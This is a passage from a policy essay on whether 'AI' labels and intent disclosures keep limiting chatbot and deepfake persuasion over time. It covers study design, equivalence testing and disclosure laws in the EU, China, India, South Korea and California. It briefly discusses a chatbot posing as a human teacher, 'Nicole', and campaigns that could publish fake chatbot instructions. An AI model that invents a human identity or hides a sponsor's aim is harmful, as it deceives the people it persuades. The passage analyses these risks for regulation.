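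A milder method, Lee bounds, assumes that the label affects dropout in only one direction. Researchers remove the highest or lowest answers from the group with more returners until the return rates match. Hackenburg and colleagues used it when dropout differed between conditions, and the AI's lead over humans remained, but that lead was several points. If 72% of one group and 70% of another return, trimming can move the first group's average by about 1.6 points in either direction, enough to erase most of a 2-point gap.

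So it is better to keep people in the study. Zhou and Fishbach halved dropout with two simple instructions. In one, they told people how important it was not to quit midway. Researchers can also pick a random sample of those who fail to return and try much harder to reach them, for instance by offering more money. The answers from this sample would show whether people who drop out differ from those who stay.

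### Reading the results

To find out whether a label's protection fades, researchers have to test the change in protection directly. Finding significant protection on the first day and no significant protection a month later isn't enough to show that it faded. *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) gives an example using p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. A p-value of 0.005 usually counts as strong evidence and one of 0.2 as none. Yet if they came from two identical experiments, the two estimates would differ by only about 1.1 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

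Researchers should also avoid treating "not significant" as "no effect". Lakens found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and in almost all of them the conclusion was based on a non-significant result. Researchers can instead use an equivalence test, with bounds chosen in advance. If the confidence interval includes both zero and a difference large enough to matter, the result is inconclusive.

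The bounds have to narrow as the message's effect fades. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's bounds of 3.7 points were reasonable for a message that moved people by 12.6 points. If the message's effect has shrunk to 4 points after a month, a label could remove nine-tenths of it and the label's effect would still fall within those bounds. A bound of one point would be more sensible, but it would require about 10,700 people per group. Few studies will therefore be able to show that protection has gone, although many will be able to show that some remains.

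Isager and Fitzgerald recommend a three-sided test, which checks whether an effect lies within, above or below the equivalence bounds. The added checks don't raise error rates or reduce power. The test suits labels well because a label could give worthwhile protection, give practically none, or make the message more persuasive.

In the table below, U is the message's effect without the label, L is its effect with the label, and the gap is U − L. "Clear" means too large to be chance.

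| Conclusion | Immediate test | Delayed test |
|---|---|---|
| The label never worked | U is clear, but the gap is within the bounds | Any change needs another explanation |
| Protection faded | The gap is clear | U is still clear, but the gap is within the bounds |
| The share of protection held | The gap is clear | U and the gap have shrunk in proportion, and the gap is still clear |
| The message rebounded | L is below U, but not below zero | L has clearly risen |
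| A boomerang wore off | L is below zero | L has moved back towards zero |
| Nothing is left to protect against | The gap is clear | U is practically zero |
| The study was too small | Any | The gap could be zero or large enough to matter |

A result can match two rows, because when a message's effect rebounds, some of the protection is usually lost too. But researchers who see the gap narrow should check which group moved before they call it a rebound. They need the no-message group to do this, because without it they could mistake a general drift in opinion for a rebound.

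### Labels in an ordinary feed

Even a well-run study of this kind would show people one message and one label, but someone scrolling through social media may see dozens of labels in a week. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suspect that a disclosure may lose its effect as people get used to it. But repetition could also help, if people gradually learn which accounts post AI-generated material.

Repeated messages are a separate complication. In many of the older sleeper-effect experiments, participants received the message more than once, often on the pretext of judging its content first and its style afterwards. This makes the arguments more memorable, but it isn't much like seeing the same claim in three different posts over two weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues also leave open whether repeated conversations with an AI would sustain or increase its effect.

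Researchers could study this with a mock feed that participants open every day for two weeks. Every participant would see the message five times. One group would see a label each time, a second group only the first time, and a third group never. Researchers could compare the second and third groups to learn whether one early label still protects people who keep seeing the message without it. They could compare the first and second groups to learn whether repeating the label helps.

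To test whether people get used to labels, researchers would also have to vary how many of the other posts carry one. Each group of participants should see a different number, with one group seeing no labels at all, because labels on some posts can make the others seem more authentic. Each extra condition could need thousands more participants, so it makes sense to run the single-exposure study first and include only the labels that worked in the later feed study.

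## What disclosure laws require, and what fading would mean for them

The EU, China, India, South Korea and California have all adopted rules on AI labels without waiting for such a study. These rules specify who must see a label and when, but not what people should still remember or believe a month later.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, sets out disclosure duties and has applied since 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the rules on high-risk AI to December 2027. The law firm Goodwin points out in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) that the amendment did not change the substance of the disclosure duties. Companies with generative AI systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026, now past, to add machine-readable marks, according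 to Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm.

Three of the duties in Article 50 matter for persuasion:

- Companies that provide chatbots must design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.
- Companies that provide AI systems for generating text, images, audio or video must add marks to the output that software can read.
- Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. So must anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest.

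Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

The exceptions are broad. The European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets them in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). A private person who makes a deepfake and spreads it on social media doesn't have to label it under the Act, and neither does a platform that merely carries it. Deepfakes from before 2 August 2026 don't need labels. Satire and fiction need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work. Text needs no label if a knowledgeable person has reviewed its substance, including the facts, and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication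 from the Commission* (2026) put off applying them until they are formally adopted in all EU languages.

Gallegos and colleagues corrected by hand the factual errors in the AI's argument for paying college athletes. If a newspaper did the same, reviewed the rest of the argument and took responsibility for it, its readers in the EU would probably see no label, because of the exception for text.

A notice must reach people no later than their first interaction with the system or their first exposure to the content. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026), a voluntary code by independent experts, describes what labels on deepfakes and published text should look like. Their main element is the letters "AI". The label can go near the headline of an article. In a video, it should appear at the start, after advertising breaks and, where possible,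 at regular intervals. About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July (European Commission, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the part on machine-readable marks.

The code also asks signatories to build the label into the content or display it so that it looks like part of the content. A built-in label is more likely to remain when someone takes a screenshot or cuts out a clip. But the Act does not require platforms to keep labels on content that other people upload, although the Commission encourages them to. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent marking of realistic fakes among the steps the largest platforms may take to reduce risks to society.

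### Political advertising, and rules outside the EU

The EU requires more disclosure in political advertising. Under Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025, a political advertisement must carry a label identifying it as political and naming its sponsor. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain, an advertiser who uses personal data to target people must also tell them the main criteria and logic of the targeting. The label must stay on when others spread the advertisement. The regulation was not written for chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr consider its approach a better model for chatbot rules than Article 50.

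China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. AI services must add visible labels to content that could confuse the public, and hidden ones to the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and, if they find it, show users a visible notice. If the label is missing but the uploader declares the content to be AI-generated, the platform must mark it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform itself detects signs of AI, it must mark the content as suspected AI-generated content.

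India's amended rules for internet companies took effect on 20 February 2026. Services that let people create synthetic content must label it and embed lasting metadata where feasible, and they may not let users remove either. Large social media platforms must ask uploaders whether content is synthetic, check their answers and display a label if it is.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, although the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The Act requires companies that offer AI products and services to tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI, and to label its output. It places no duty on someone who merely reposts a video.

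Since 2019, California has banned the use of bots that hide their artificial identity in order to deceive people into buying something or voting a certain way. Since January 2026, the state has also required operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could take it for a human. They must also remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours. The state's AI Transparency Act, which covers images, video and audio but not text, requires large AI providers to embed a hidden disclosure and to offer users a visible one. A 2025 amendment set the act's start date at 2 August 2026 and gave large platforms until 2027 to show users the origin data they find in files.

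| Rule | Who must disclose | When people see the notice | When content is copied or reshared | Must the purpose be disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: chatbots | Provider | By the first interaction | – | No |
| EU AI Act: deepfakes and public-interest text | Professional user of the AI | By the first exposure | Platforms may keep the label but don't have to | No |
| EU political advertising | Sponsor and publisher | With the advertisement | Label must stay | Partly: its political nature and sponsor |
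| China | AI services, platforms and uploaders | With the content | Platforms must look for hidden labels and show a notice | No |
| India | AI services and large platforms | With the content | Services may not let users remove labels | No |
| South Korea | AI companies | Before use and on the output | No duty on people who repost | No |
| California: companion chatbots | Operator | During the conversation, with reminders for minors | – | No |
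| California: AI Transparency Act | Large AI providers, later platforms | If the user adds a visible label | Platforms must show origin data from 2027 | No |

Even California's law on bots, which applies only to bots with certain purposes, lets an operator comply by disclosing that the bot is a bot, without disclosing a purpose such as winning votes. The European Commission's guidelines go a little further for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as booking and negotiating. The guidelines call for agents to disclose whom they are acting for, and people can sometimes guess the purpose from the name.

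### Four aims, and the one that depends on memory

Whether fading matters depends on what lawmakers want a label to do. They may want it to inform people when they see the content, prevent impersonation, make content traceable or limit persuasion.

When an AI phones a parent, imitates their daughter and asks for money, a notice at the start of the call has worked if the parent hangs up, even if they forget its exact wording by the weekend. Similarly, someone who learns that a helpline uses a chatbot can ask for a human at once. Tracing doesn't depend on the audience's memory, because an investigator can read a video's watermark years after everyone has forgotten the video.

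A label meant to limit persuasion, unlike one meant only to inform, has to keep working until people act on their opinions. If it halves a deepfake's effect on the first day but removes none of it by election day, it has failed to limit persuasion, however well it informed viewers. The two aims overlap somewhat, because people also act later on information they received earlier. A patient may get advice from a chatbot on Monday and follow it on Friday. If by Friday they no longer remember or care that it came from an AI, the notice did inform them, but it no longer limits how much they rely on the advice.

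The EU has all four aims. In its guidelines, the Commission lists impersonation, fraud, deception and "manipulation at scale" among the risks that Article 50 should reduce, along with harm to democratic processes. Yet the code describes the label on deepfakes and published text as information about whether the content is artificial, not whether it is trustworthy. This label can serve the first three aims. To reduce manipulation, it would also have to change what people believe, and labels apparently don't do that for policy arguments.

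### Notices that stay on screen or come back later

In the Commission's view, a single prominent notice before the first interaction will usually satisfy the chatbot rule. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a longer display, showing their AI-label group a card before the chat and a banner throughout it. The chatbot persuaded this group as much as it persuaded people who saw neither. A longer display mainly helps people who would otherwise have missed the notice.

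For deepfakes, where warnings reduce belief, the timing of the notice matters more. The EU requires the notice by the time a viewer is first exposed. The sleeper-effect experiments suggest that belief is less likely to rebound after a notice given beforehand than after a later correction. But when Brashier and colleagues tested people a week later, "true" and "false" tags had worked best if shown after the headline. Lawmakers can hardly ask platforms to hold back a label until the end of a video, because many viewers would leave or share the video before then. Platforms could avoid choosing by showing the label at both the start and the end. The code's repeated icons come close to this, although they are meant to reach people who join late or see only a clip.

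None of this helps once the video is over. The reminders that kept fact-checks effective reached people in the days after they read the fact-checks, whereas the reminders in current rules come during the conversation. The Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, and its examples include health advice, financial advice and AI companions but not political persuasion.

A rule could require a reminder a few days later, but the operator of a political chatbot would then have to record which issues each user discussed and contact them again. Many people would find that intrusive, and European data protection law treats political opinions as especially sensitive. Reminders about deepfakes would be less intrusive, since platforms already know which videos a user has watched.

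### Marks that bring a label back

Machine-readable marks deal with forgetting more directly than the other labelling options, because a platform could use them to show a label every time a video reappears. Viewers would not need to remember the label from an earlier viewing. China already requires platforms to look for such marks. The EU's Act requires providers of AI systems to add them, but doesn't require platforms to look for them. Providers must also offer a way to check content, which helps people who are already suspicious enough to use it.

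Under the code, images, audio and video should carry two kinds of mark. One is digitally signed metadata, which can show whether the record has been tampered with but is lost if someone films the screen. The other is an invisible watermark in the content itself, which is harder to remove.

Marks work much less well for text. Plain text on a website or in a chat can't carry metadata, so only the watermark is left. The European Commission's code exempts texts shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. The argument about college athletes is about a hundred words long, so it would need no mark when someone copies it out of a chatbot. Watermarks in longer texts are less reliable than those in images, and the code lets providers restrict the tool for detecting text watermarks to verified experts.

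Seeing a label again might restore its protection, but this is untested, and it could only happen when people see the content again. The woman who repeats the $178,000 figure at dinner passes on the message without any file that could carry a mark.

### Disclosing what a chatbot is for

Unlike the AI label, an intent disclosure reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by half. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that it reduced persuasion on all 60 policies they tested. They propose adding such a disclosure to the AI label rather than replacing the label. Nobody has tested whether the disclosure's protection lasts, so lawmakers who adopted it would be relying on evidence of its immediate effect.

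This kind of disclosure would also be harder to write into law. An assistant that answers questions about anything has no single aim to disclose, so a rule would have to pick out chatbots that work for a campaign, an advertiser or some other sponsor. The disclosure would also depend on the operator's honesty. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed participants the chatbot's real instructions, but a dishonest campaign could publish harmless fake ones. The two researchers therefore want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. An auditor could compare the published instructions with those the system actually received, but would miss cases where a company had trained a model to favour a cause without mentioning it in any instructions.

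Disclosing intent would also hurt honest campaigns. Participants who saw the intent disclosure rated the chatbot about five points colder on a 100-point scale than those who saw only the AI label. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that governments may want to use chatbots to inform people. A health ministry that openly set out to persuade people to get vaccinated could expect a similar reaction, even if everything its chatbot told them was accurate.

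### Limits on conduct

Lawmakers can also restrict what an AI system does, which protects people whether or not anyone remembers a label. The EU recently amended its rules to ban AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent. A label would do little for the people in these images, which the EU describes in its reasons for the amendment as a form of sexual violence.

Persuasion is harder to ban because most of it is legitimate. The AI Act already prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm, but this is unlikely to cover a chatbot that offers accurate arguments for a tuition policy. Narrower rules might be more workable. They could ban chatbots from inventing a human identity and profession, as one did with "Nicole" the teacher, or ban instructions to hide a sponsor's aim.

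Some evidence suggests that limits on an AI's conduct can reduce persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues held their AI to a human debater's pace and length, it persuaded people less. But it also made fewer factual claims, so a law capping the length of replies would also give people less information. Such a law would raise free speech questions that a label mostly avoids. A ban on false identities would have much smaller drawbacks, though the comparison between "Nicole" and the openly artificial assistant suggests it wouldn't reduce persuasion much on a topic like tuition. Its main benefit would be stopping the deception itself.

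### What labelling costs

People may stop noticing labels that they see all day. The Commission warns of this "banner blindness" in its guidelines and advises companies to fit notices to the context. Labeling everything as a precaution is therefore risky. If birthday cards and fabricated scenes of riots carry the same "AI" label, viewers have little reason to notice it on the riot scenes.

Labels also make people doubt accurate content. The Commission gives the example of a weather service that uses AI to write a storm warning for social media. The warning needs a label unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes responsibility for publishing it. In the experiment by Long and colleagues, an AI disclosure made genuine health messages slightly less credible, and it might do the same to a storm warning. The exception for reviewed text reduces this problem, since an official who checks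 the warning can publish it without a label. The exception also gives publishers a reason to check their facts, which may help readers more than a label would.

The experiments on labelled images found that when people see labels on some content, they judge unlabelled content to be more authentic. The same exceptions make this problem worse. In the EU, deepfakes that private individuals post, fakes from before August 2026 and AI-written articles that an editor has reviewed can all legally go unlabelled. Unlabelled content also includes whatever people illegally fail to label.

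A simple calculation shows when this could cancel the benefit. Suppose that labels lower belief in misleading AI images by *a* points, that belief in the unlabelled ones rises by *b* points, and that a share *s* of the images carry labels. Average belief falls only if

*s* × *a* > (1 − *s*) × *b*

If a label lowers belief in a misleading image by 4 points and the absence of a label raises it by 2 (both numbers are invented), platforms have to label more than a third of misleading images to reduce average belief in them. Labelling 60% would lower average belief by 1.6 points, while labelling only 20% would raise it by 0.8. This calculation leaves out the benefit that genuine photographs also gain credibility when other images carry labels. It also treats all misleading images as equally harmful, although the ones that escape labelling may be the most harmful.

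That seems likely, because labels depend on honest deployers. A company with a brand to protect will probably comply, but someone running a covert influence campaign has a strong reason not to. The code requires signatories' terms of use or documentation to forbid removing marks, but states that signatories can't guarantee compliance by others. The Act also applies to people outside the EU who intend their deepfakes to be seen there, though a fine does little to deter someone European authorities can't identify.

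### Whether to require labels that don't reduce persuasion

In the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, describes the guidelines as "helping citizens know when they are interacting with AI". On this view, the rules are mainly meant to inform people, so a label can succeed without changing anyone's opinion. People may want to know that a condolence letter or a news report came from a machine even if they would judge its content the same way.

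Gallegos and several other researchers from the college-sports experiment are more cautious in *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief. They accept that labels may improve transparency but warn that labels alone may not be enough. They also suggest media literacy education and reducing the reach of AI-generated content. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr go further and consider rules about authenticity probably the wrong template for chatbots. They argue that covert influence is objectionable because its purpose is hidden, and a label does not reveal that purpose.

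Labels could give false assurance. A company complies with Article 50 if people can easily see and understand the notice, whatever they believe afterwards. A political campaign could meet that standard with a chatbot that moves opinions by 13 points, then cite the label as proof that it had dealt with the risk of manipulation. Lawmakers might also accept the label as proof and see less need for rules on sponsors or deceptive conduct.

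These positions are compatible. Virkkunen's argument justifies telling people that they are talking to an AI, and the evidence on persuasion gives no reason to stop. But the Commission also promises less manipulation, and even immediate tests of plain AI labels on policy arguments give little support for that promise. The Commission could keep the requirement and drop the promise, or ask for evidence from delayed tests before it counts a label as a safeguard against manipulation.
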